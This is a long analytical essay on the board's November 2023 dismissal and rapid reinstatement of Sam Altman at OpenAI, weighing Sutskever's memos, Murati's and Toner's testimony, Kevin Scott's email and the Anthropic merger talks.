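Published accounts differ on the length of the file. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the memo on Altman ran to 52 pages. In *OpenAI #16*, the newsletter writer thezvi summarised an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026, and gave a figure of seventy pages of Slack messages covering both Altman and Brockman. The larger figure may include the Brockman memo, which would then be about 18 pages long, though this is an inference. At the time of the deposition, Musk's lawyers did not have the Brockman memo, and they argued with Sutskever's lawyers about whether they had ever asked for it.

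The reports also differ on how long Sutskever worked on his case. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified at trial that he gathered evidence for about a year. CNN's report of the same testimony, carried in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), gives the period as "months". In the same updates, a local reporter wrote that Sutskever had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year, and Bloomberg Government gave the same account.

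Sutskever's deposition supports the shorter period of collecting. He said that during his year of doubts he was *considering* a removal, and he rejected the word "planning". He began collecting screenshots only when the directors asked for them. The memo also has a section on GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, so he must have written at least that part in the autumn. Reuters probably conflated the year of doubts with the much shorter period of compiling. However, he may have kept some material earlier, and he told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

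The difference slightly affects how selective the evidence is likely to be. A scientist who spends a year collecting his boss's worst moments is campaigning against him and will probably ignore the good ones. He has less time to be selective if he is answering a request for screenshots, but the directors had asked for evidence to support a charge, so he was very unlikely to include occasions when Altman had been helpful and frank.

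### What Sutskever had not checked

Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever on the memo section by section, asking where each claim came from and whether he had checked it with anyone who would know. The table lists the main allegations she covered. Jakub Pachocki, who appears in the last row, was a senior researcher whom Altman had promoted.

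| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | Who else could have confirmed it | Did Sutskever ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported a legal opinion on GPT-4 Turbo's safety review | Murati | Jason Kwon, who gave legal advice | No |
| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating Lightcap | Lightcap | No |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between them | No |
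| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own experience, at least in part | Pachocki | He did not say |

The Y Combinator claim had passed through two people before it reached the directors, and it is disputed. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, objected to The New Yorker's account of how Altman left, although thezvi thought his objection did not contradict the article. Sutskever also included an unflattering story, again from Murati, about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer, and never asked Brockman about it.

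Some of the memo has little to do with candour. Sutskever criticised Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said in the deposition that he didn't know Amodei's exact conditions but thought Altman should have rejected them outright. That would make Altman an indecisive manager, but it wouldn't be a lie. It also isn't obvious why the independent directors needed to hear about it in 2023, about three years after Amodei had left.

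Sutskever conceded that he had not checked his evidence. He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but as a reason to investigate further. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. At trial the following May, he again confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying".

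### An illustration: how far five incidents should move a director

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the common source matters. Suppose a director initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the chief executive regularly misleads the board. She then hears of five incidents, each of which she is twice as likely to hear about if the charge is true as if it is false.

A sceptical director who sees a 10 per cent chance that the charge is true starts with odds of 1 to 9. Each incident doubles those odds, provided that it is independent of the others, so five incidents multiply them by 32. That gives odds of 32 to 9, or 78 per cent, and the director should now think the charge is probably true.

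Now suppose all five stories come from one colleague, and that if she has misread the chief executive once, she has misread him every time. The director has then learned only that this colleague distrusts him, so the odds double just once, to 2 to 9, and the director's belief rises to only 18 per cent. The director's file is the same length in both cases and would feel just as convincing.

A few phone calls could make up much of the difference. If other people confirm two of the five stories from their own knowledge, those two stories and the colleague's remaining testimony give the director three independent pieces of evidence. The odds that the charge is true are then 8 to 9, or 47 per cent. But the evidence is weaker if the person compiling the file left out everything favourable. Each incident might then be only one and a half times as likely if the charge is true as if it is false, and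 even five independent incidents would put the probability at about 46 per cent.

These figures don't measure Altman's honesty. The real case lies somewhere between one source and five, because the directors were not relying only on Murati. They remembered the dispute over who controlled the Startup Fund and learning about ChatGPT from Twitter, and Sutskever had dealt with Altman himself for eight years. A board might also reasonably think that a 47 per cent chance of being misled is far too high for a company with OpenAI's mission. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors read the documents that way, believing that Altman's job entrusted him with the future of humanity and that they could not trust him. Still, a director who puts the chance at 47 per cent and can easily get more evidence should normally get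 it before voting.

### Murati's evidence and the other witnesses

Murati has since told her story under oath, so nobody now has to rely on Sutskever's version of it. In testimony that Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported, she said her concern was that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had at times deceived her and others, undermined her in her job and set executives against each other. (Bloomberg Government has her accusing Musk of creating the chaos, which must be a slip.)

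Mira Murati, the main source for the case against Altman, testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared "the company completely blowing up". The directors apparently did not know that she disagreed with their conclusion when they made her interim chief executive. Fortune (2025) listed her with Sutskever among the executives who had reportedly questioned Altman's suitability for the role, but she could have had those doubts and still thought that removing him would be worse.

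Her account of the facts is more believable because she had not wanted Altman out, and so had less motive to exaggerate in 2023. By the time she testified, she ran her own AI start-up, which gave her some interest in Altman's reputation, but the screenshots date from before she left OpenAI.

The other directors' evidence is partly independent of hers. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 jurors watched recorded testimony in which a former director who had voted for the dismissal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". This opinion concerns the effect of Altman's conduct on OpenAI as a whole, so it goes further than the board's notice.

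The New Yorker described how McCauley learned of one safety lapse by chance. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the lapse "was kind of completely ignored". This account makes it more likely that the trial reporter who placed GPT-4 Turbo's release in India had confused two incidents. It is also better evidence for the directors' charge than most of what Sutskever sent them, because it concerns something Altman failed to tell the board itself, and it did not come through Murati. It does not prove that Altman knew of the breach when he gave the briefing.

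The New Yorker also reported an old agreement among three of the directors. When Altman became chief executive, he told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three confirmed the agreement. The rest of the board was alarmed when it later found out, since Altman had in effect given two colleagues a power that belonged to the whole board. Altman disputed this description and said he had taken the job only because he was asked to. Brockman called the arrangement informal and said Altman's offer had been "purely altruistic". Even on Brockman's account, the other directors should have known that the chief executive had promised to resign at the request of two people who worked for him, and any of the three could have told them.

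Amodei also kept notes, and he reached a conclusion like Sutskever's: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." He wrote that he had found a provision in a contract with Microsoft that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not remember this. Amodei and Sutskever were never close, which makes their agreement more credible, though Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. It isn't clear whether the independent directors knew about his notes in 2023. If they didn't, the notes may be evidence that the charge was true, but not that the directors had good grounds for it.

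Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in either man's papers. They described many small alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job or telling contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. A reader might dismiss any one of these. The pattern fits Toner's account, but it would also roughly fit if Altman were a disorganised manager who disliked giving people bad news.

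### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In October 2023, when the independent directors were already hearing complaints about Altman, he objected to a paper that one of them, Toner, had published. In it she criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyers that he had found this strange, and that for a sitting director it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He and Altman discussed whether to ask her to leave the board, and Sutskever supported the idea at least at one point.

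In her 2024 interview, which Transformer transcribed, Toner alleged that Altman had lied to other directors in order to push her out. She said the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal by then. If she is right about the lies, the episode is a direct example of what the board charged him with. A chief executive could fairly object to a director who publicly favours a competitor, so Altman's effort to remove her was deceptive only if he misrepresented someone's views to achieve it. Sutskever is the obvious witness, but he remembered none of the specifics of the conversation with Altman, only that it took place.

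OpenAI's lawyers hinted at another explanation, that Toner was partial to Anthropic. They asked Sutskever about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about its links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a co-founder of Anthropic. Sutskever had only vague knowledge of Toner's part in this. These connections are weak evidence of a motive, and they would not explain the votes of D'Angelo and McCauley.

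Altman was trying to get rid of Toner, and that probably influenced her vote to dismiss him, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the board's decision. Her early example of his failure to inform the board was ChatGPT's launch, a year earlier, and Sutskever had his own reasons for wanting Altman dismissed.

Sutskever's brief support for removing Toner is hard to reconcile with a long-laid plot against Altman. He needed directors who were not on Altman's side, and Toner was one of the few who might vote with him, so a careful plotter would not have helped to remove her. Perhaps he was hiding his intentions from Altman, or perhaps he hadn't yet decided to act. Both fit his remark that he had been considering Altman's removal without planning it.

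### Altman's replies

Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings", according to Wang's updates. He disagreed with witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that. He also criticised the way the board had handled his removal, which he called an "incredible betrayal".

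These answers are a better defense against Sutskever's charge that Altman lied than against the board's weaker charge that he was not consistently candid. If Altman misunderstood others or they misunderstood him, he did not lie, but the directors could still have been left ill-informed. They may have been wrong about his character and still right that they could not rely on what he told them. Finding out would require examining each incident, and for most of them Altman has either not given his version or says he doesn't remember.

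In a tense call after Altman's dismissal, the board pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality," according to people on the call who spoke to The New Yorker. Altman said he did not recall this. Someone who had just lost his job and was being pressed to confess might well say this without admitting anything, though it sounds damaging.

In an earlier essay, *Reflections*, Altman wrote about the lessons of the episode in general terms. He said he had learned the value of a board with diverse viewpoints and broad experience, and that "good governance requires a lot of trust and credibility", a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #10*. The directors would have agreed, and would have applied that standard to Altman, whom they had accused of not being consistently candid with them.

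Altman admitted the most in a post of 11 April 2026, written the day after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house and within a week of The New Yorker's article. Kotova reported that he called the article "inflammatory" but apologised to people he might have offended. He said he had made "a lot of mistakes" and was not proud of his fear of conflict or his behaviour in confrontations with the previous board. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that he was writing soon after a traumatic event, so it would be unfair to treat each phrase as a considered legal admission.

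Altman's fear of conflict fits the evidence fairly well. A manager who fears conflict will tend to agree with whoever is in the room, and if two colleagues want opposite things, he will sooner or later tell them opposite things. That is very close to Murati's complaint. A former director gave The New Yorker a harsher explanation, saying that Altman combined a strong wish to please people with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving them. Whether or not that diagnosis is right, a director would receive much the same information under either explanation.

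### Safety, rivalry and commercial pressure

The directors had explained so little that other people guessed at their reasons. A common theory was that the dispute was really over the safety of OpenAI's models. In 2025, Fortune still attributed the dismissal to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety".

Safety seems to have been part of why candour mattered so much to these directors, but there is no good evidence that they dismissed Altman over a model they wanted to stop. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included the creation of safe AGI among those goals. He had made a similar point in the memos about the environment Altman created. He was arguing that a company whose executives distrust each other won't build AGI safely, not that a particular product was dangerous.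 The complaints about safety reviews were about Altman's account of them, and the WilmerHale review found that product safety had not driven the decision.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, thought the cause was much more personal. At 7.31 am on Sunday 19 November 2023, he emailed Satya Nadella, Brad Smith and other senior colleagues his "best understanding" of what had happened. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) identified the email as a document from *Musk v. Altman*, and *Why Sam Altman was fired* printed its text.

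Scott wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over two things. The first was the allocation of staff and GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI's researchers always wanted more of them and resented the share that went to Applied, the division responsible for ChatGPT and other products. The second was the rise of Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever. According to Scott, Pachocki had overtaken Sutskever by solving a problem on which Sutskever had made little progress for years, and Altman had then promoted Pachocki to lead the main research on new models. Scott believed Sutskever had taken this "very, very hard".

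In a normal company, Scott went on, an employee who lost such an argument would have to accept the decision or quit. At OpenAI the employee was also a founder and a director, and he could take his case to a board that Scott considered inexperienced and easily persuaded. Scott wrote that two of the directors were "effective altruism folks". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has focused heavily on the dangers of AI. He thought the two directors would have been happy to build AGI-like systems just to study them.

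The email is good evidence of what a well-placed executive at OpenAI's largest investor believed two days after the dismissal, but weaker evidence of why the directors acted. Scott had learned of the decision from Murati ten or fifteen minutes before Altman did, and nothing in his email suggests that he had seen the memos or spoken to the independent directors. He was helping Microsoft's head of communications prepare an account of events, and he plainly admired Altman, who he thought had made the right decision on both the chips and the promotion.

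Sutskever's own memo supports the part of Scott's account about a rivalry with Pachocki, though. In a section on Pachocki, Sutskever accused Altman of undermining him and setting Pachocki against him. Scott treated the rivalry as a matter of hurt pride, while Sutskever treated it as an example of deception because Altman had told the two men different things, but both descriptions can be accurate.

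The timing doesn't fit the rivalry theory well. Scott said Pachocki's progress had accelerated in the weeks before the dismissal, but Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. The rivalry may have led Sutskever to act on his doubts, but it probably didn't cause them. It also doesn't explain why Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were receptive, unless they were simply gullible, and they had their own complaints that had nothing to do with Pachocki.

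By 2026, Sutskever had strong financial reasons to soften his account of Altman. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He has also founded a competing company, so he isn't a neutral witness. He admitted that his methods were poor but stood by the substance of his account.

The commercial explanation overlaps with Scott's point about chips. OpenAI was becoming a product company, and some people in research thought it was neglecting its purpose. The clearest example involves a team that Sutskever and Jan Leike led to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI publicly pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent,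 and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him the commitment had never been realistic.

The same facts fit a dispute about safety, a quarrel over resources or a broken promise, which is a good reason not to insist on a single hidden cause. It is also a reason to be careful with the commercial explanation. Wanting more chips for products is an ordinary business judgement, and a board can overrule its chief executive on that without dismissing him. To do so, the board needs to know what he has promised and what he has delivered. There is no public evidence that the directors asked for those figures or that Altman gave them false ones.

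## How the dismissal was carried out and reversed

By the middle of November 2023, the independent directors had Sutskever's memos and his vote. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), the New Yorker investigation, reported that they had been discussing with him for weeks whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run OpenAI. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

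Only four of the six directors signed, so they presumably used the two-step process in the bylaws and removed Altman and Brockman from the board first. In that case, neither man had a vote by the time of Friday's video call, which only announced the decision.

### Weeks of secrecy

The directors kept their plan quiet because they thought Altman would stop them if he found out. They had some reason to think so. In deposition excerpts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner described an attempt to remove D'Angelo in April 2023. Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because his company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. But under the test for conflicts that the directors had already agreed on, a director could not be closely involved with a company training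 its own frontier models, and Quora wasn't training any.

When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was making communication difficult inside the company. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about it, but Toner said she later learned that Altman had never tried to solve the problem. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director after a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. That is her interpretation, and a director whose company buys from OpenAI's rivals does have some conflict of interest. But Altman also tried to remove Toner that autumn, and McCauley testified that he had falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave. Altman's general reply to such charges is that he was not trying to deceive the board.

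The one-vote margin was another reason for secrecy. Suppose, for illustration, that once Altman started lobbying, each of the four directors had a 15 per cent chance of changing sides, independently of the others. Before the vote, the plan needed all four, and the chance that all would hold firm would be only about 52 per cent. After the vote, those four were the whole board, and bringing Altman back took three votes. The chance that three or more would change sides would be about 1 per cent, so under these assumptions, acting first made the decision very unlikely to be reversed.

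The directors reversed the dismissal within five days because the pressure that followed fell on all of them at once and they did not decide independently. Secrecy had only postponed Altman's resistance, because on the afternoon of 17 November he could still rally staff, executives and Microsoft in the same ways he could have in October.

The directors had a head start of several weeks, but secrecy made it hard to prepare. They couldn't ask executives whether they would stay, or find out what the staff thought of Altman, without risking a leak. They had to guess, and at least one of them, Sutskever, guessed wrong. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

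The directors also passed over a milder option. They could have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers looked into the complaints, which would have let him respond and given the directors time to find a successor. He would have lobbied against the directors in the meantime, but staff might have found it easier to wait for the result of an inquiry than to accept a dismissal that nobody would explain. Once the directors had announced that they no longer had confidence in Altman, they could hardly claim to still be investigating.

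### Friday 17 November

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever invited him to the video call, according to the copy of the New Yorker article on Readwise. The call took place at noon Pacific time. Murati had told Kevin Scott at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about the decision at about 11.45. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported it in Fortune by 12.40 (the story is stamped 3.40 pm Eastern time). Microsoft therefore had less than an hour's notice before the news was public, and it heard too late for the directors to use any advice it might have given.

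The announcement is the best evidence of what the directors expected. OpenAI said the board "anticipates a seamless transition" under Murati while it searched for a permanent chief executive. It noted that she already led research, product and safety, and expressed "the utmost confidence" in her.

The directors also expected to keep Brockman. They announced that he would step down as board chair but keep his job at the company, reporting to the chief executive. He resigned the same day and wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did" (Fortune, 2023).

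OpenAI lost Brockman partly because the four directors acted in secret. They could have outvoted him at an ordinary meeting and left him on the board, but he would have had notice of it and might have warned Altman. So they removed him, a founder they wanted to keep at the company, from the board without giving a reason, and told him only after telling Altman. By Friday night the company had lost its president as well as its chief executive. Brockman was the most senior person who might have reassured the staff that the company would carry on as before.

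### The missing examples

On Friday the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, and they gave none over the weekend. On Sunday they issued a second, firmer statement, calling the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

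Lawyers may have contributed to the board's silence. The directors had confided in almost nobody else, and a detailed accusation that turned out to be wrong could have given Altman grounds to sue. Atkins reported that witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed the board's handling of the dismissal on bad legal advice. It is unclear from this account whether the lawyers told the directors to say nothing or just failed to warn them how silence would look.

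The directors also had to protect Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots. If they had published them, the staff would have learned that their new chief executive had helped to remove the old one. Murati could have told them herself, but Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered.

But this reason applies to only a small part of the evidence. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents listed by a lawyer had contributed to the decision. Heath printed the list. The table shows how the directors learned of each incident and whether they could have mentioned it without exposing Murati.

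| Incident | How the directors knew | Would it have exposed Murati? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | They were in the discussions | No |
| He said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | He told the board so | Probably not |
| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had skipped joint safety review | An employee mentioned it to McCauley | No |
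| He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Toner saw it on Twitter | No |
| He misrepresented McCauley's opinion of Toner's place on the board | McCauley knew what she had said | No |
| He misrepresented the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo | Screenshots | Yes |

Some of these would have been unconvincing in public. The first looks like an ordinary disagreement about candidates. According to Toner, Altman mostly proposed people with commercial start-up experience, while the board was also considering AI safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. The fifth would seem like gossip to anyone who didn't already care who sits on OpenAI's board. An employee who saw the whole list might well have thought Altman was careless with his directors and still wanted him back.

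The directors had a better example in the OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner testified that D'Angelo was at a dinner where other guests asked him how the fund was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman, as Toner understood it, owned the fund. The evidence for this example was an email exchange in which Altman had taken part, so the directors did not need to rely on Murati. Altman has since said that he held the position for tax reasons and never made any money from it. If the directors had cited the fund, he would probably have said so that weekend, and the public argument would have been about whether he should have told his board.

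The directors explained themselves privately to Murati, who wrote in a text to Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". They seem to have thought they owed the reasons to the person running the company, but not to the several hundred people who worked there. Meanwhile, Altman's colleagues gave their own explanations, including Lightcap's "breakdown in communications". If the directors had published examples on Friday, Altman would have had to respond to them. By Monday, anything they published would have looked like an excuse made up under pressure.

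### An interim chief executive who wanted Altman back

The directors had good reasons to choose Murati. She already ran most of the company and knew its products. She had also long complained about Altman. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman, she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear about them from others. Anyone who read her screenshots in the autumn of 2023 might easily have assumed she would welcome his departure.

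She did not want Altman dismissed. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to lead clearly and stop undermining her.

Toner said Murati had told the board that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" the decision. It isn't clear whether Murati said this before or after the announcement. If it was before, the directors knew their plan depended on satisfying her and went ahead without doing so. Otherwise, they had apparently never asked her the most important question, whether she would defend the dismissal to the staff.

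Murati and the directors each waited for the other to justify the dismissal. The directors thought only she could do it, because the staff trusted her and she knew the facts first-hand. Toner testified that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". She also called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and weren't transparent about the dismissal (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* quotes her as saying that the way they handled it caused "complete and utter chaos".

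Toner has a point about Murati's influence. If Murati, as interim chief executive, had told the staff that she had seen the evidence and had supplied some of it, she might have prevented much of the revolt. But the directors were responsible for finding out whether she would do this, and they had weeks to ask. They could have asked her to agree to a short public statement before anyone signed anything. If she had refused, they could have looked for someone else before Altman knew, though she might have told him.

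Murati's appointment as interim chief executive had the opposite effect from the one the directors wanted, because she used her authority over the company to help Altman and undo their decision. In the texts, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes.

### "Consistent with the mission"

At some point after the dismissal, the directors met OpenAI's executive team. Sutskever, who attended as a director, described the meeting in his deposition. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner saying "something to the effect" that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

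OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the remark, describing it as Toner saying that *allowing* the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever accepted this description. He said he could imagine extreme hypothetical circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". He did not remember how he had reacted in the room.

In December 2023, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had dismissed Altman "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). She also said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to pressure her into reversing the decision. She countered that OpenAI was a "very unusual organization" in which the nonprofit mission came first.

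On this account, Toner was answering an argument based on the assumption that whatever was good for the company was good for the mission. She did not want to destroy OpenAI. The charity's documents do not support that assumption. OpenAI had warned investors in them that the mission came before profit, and its Charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. A director would have had reason to treat the company and the mission as separate only if she could imagine the company's failure serving the mission.

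Toner's remark could be right in principle and still do a great deal of damage, because she was talking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company and whose cooperation the board badly needed. They had asked why Altman had to go, and they heard that the board might accept the loss of everything they had built. She also did not explain, at least in Sutskever's account, how OpenAI's collapse would have made AI safer. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same models for a company that owed nothing to OpenAI's charity. That practical objection to letting OpenAI collapse applies even if the company and the mission are separate things.

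The executives took the remark as a statement of intent. Murati, who was trying to get Altman reinstated, later texted him that a letter from employees "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. If she was right, a threat to resign would achieve nothing. The executives and Altman made the threat anyway, and it worked, so the directors probably cared more than she believed.

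### The Anthropic merger talks

With the executives refusing to work without Altman, the board turned to Anthropic, a competitor that Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded after leaving OpenAI. News of the approach leaked quickly. Palazzolo wrote in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about merging the two companies as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman.

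Sutskever testified under oath in 2025 about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He placed the talks on Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November, and was sure they had not happened on the Monday. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, and a second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and that the proposal then went no further. He didn't know what the obstacles were, and said the discussions had been extremely brief.

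He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, and the only reason he gave was that he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. At trial he said more mildly that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company, according to Reuters.

Toner disputed his account on social media after the deposition came out, as Marketing AI Institute noted. In her own testimony, she confirmed that the talks took place but described them less warmly. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger* quotes her as saying that making Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a machine-written and therefore not very reliable summary of a news report, adds that she described a late-night call held while the whole executive team was threatening to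 resign. It also says former directors called the merger "extremely risky".

Sutskever and Toner agree on most of this but differ over how keen she was, and perhaps over who made the first contact. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Palazzolo's version may reconcile the accounts, since the board could have asked Amodei to take the job and the merger could have come up as the way to do it. In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyers asked about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic, apparently to suggest that she favoured a competitor. A simpler explanation is that the board needed an entire leadership team within days, few people outside OpenAI could have run its research, and the Amodeis had worked there.

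The merger probably had little chance. The two companies had different investors, and Marketing AI Institute guessed that agreements with those investors were the practical obstacle. If the merger clause Amodei had found in the Microsoft contract was still in force in 2023, Microsoft could have stopped the merger on its own.

The talks show how quickly the directors' position had weakened. On Friday they expected a seamless transition, but by the end of the weekend they were considering handing the company to its rival.

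### Emmett Shear replaces Murati

On Sunday the board was also negotiating over Altman's return. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and they needed to prepare "plan b". He also complained that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". This is hard to reconcile with their statement standing firmly by his dismissal. Perhaps they would have taken him back on conditions that he and Nadella would not accept. Or D'Angelo may have been more willing to compromise than the other directors.

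Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours that night. He asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." He asked to join the board's meeting, and she told him the directors didn't want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She told him that the board was convinced he had to go and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. She wrote that the new chief executive would be some "rando twitch guy", not her.

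She meant Emmett Shear, who had co-founded Twitch, sold it to Amazon for nearly $1 billion in 2014 and left it early in 2023. He was also in the first group of founders backed by Y Combinator. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates his time as interim chief executive from 19 to 21 November. Field puts the exchange about him at around 2.30 on Monday morning, when he should already have had the job. "Tonight" is an odd word to use at that hour, so the timestamps may come from another time zone, which would place the conversation on Sunday evening in San Francisco.

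The directors replaced Murati because she was working to bring Altman back, and a board cannot run a company through a chief executive who is trying to reverse its main decision. Shear came from outside OpenAI, so he had no such loyalty, but he also had no following there. He had not seen the events that led to the dismissal, and he took over from someone in whom the board had expressed "the utmost confidence" two days earlier.

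His appointment also ended any chance the board had of winning Murati's support. While she held the job, the directors could hope she would come to agree with their decision, since she knew the reasons for it better than anyone. After they replaced her, she had nothing to lose by opposing them openly. Her name came first on the staff letter, which listed replacing her among the board's mistakes.

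Shear might have been a sensible choice on Friday. An outsider who had read the evidence and promised an independent inquiry could have told the staff that he had no part in the quarrel. The directors found him in two days during a crisis, so they could probably have found him, or someone like him, in the weeks when they were discussing Altman in secret.

### Monday and Tuesday

By Monday morning Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Early that day Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". He replied, "For real this time?" She thought so, because Sutskever had signed the staff letter.

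Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday, and he changed sides within four days. He testified that he did so "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff, which may explain why he moved so suddenly. He also had vested shares at stake, which Heath reported were worth $4 billion at the time, based on texts about what it would cost to pay employees for their equity. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been worried about losing that money.

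Sutskever's change of mind did not give Altman a majority. The three independent directors still had three of the four votes, and nobody outside the board could remove them. They could lawfully have kept Shear and governed a nearly empty company after the staff left, or they could bargain. Their legal power had not been enough to keep Altman out, but he still needed their approval to return, so they could get something in exchange for it.

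On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever voted in favour, according to Reuters. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Shear's two-day term as interim chief executive ended the same day.

### Was the process rushed?

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and the four had discussed it for weeks, so his criticism seems to apply to the last stage, which does look hurried. The directors heard the complaints, asked for the memos and signed the dismissal without questioning most of the people named in the memos. They announced the decision without an explanation ready or a successor who supported it.

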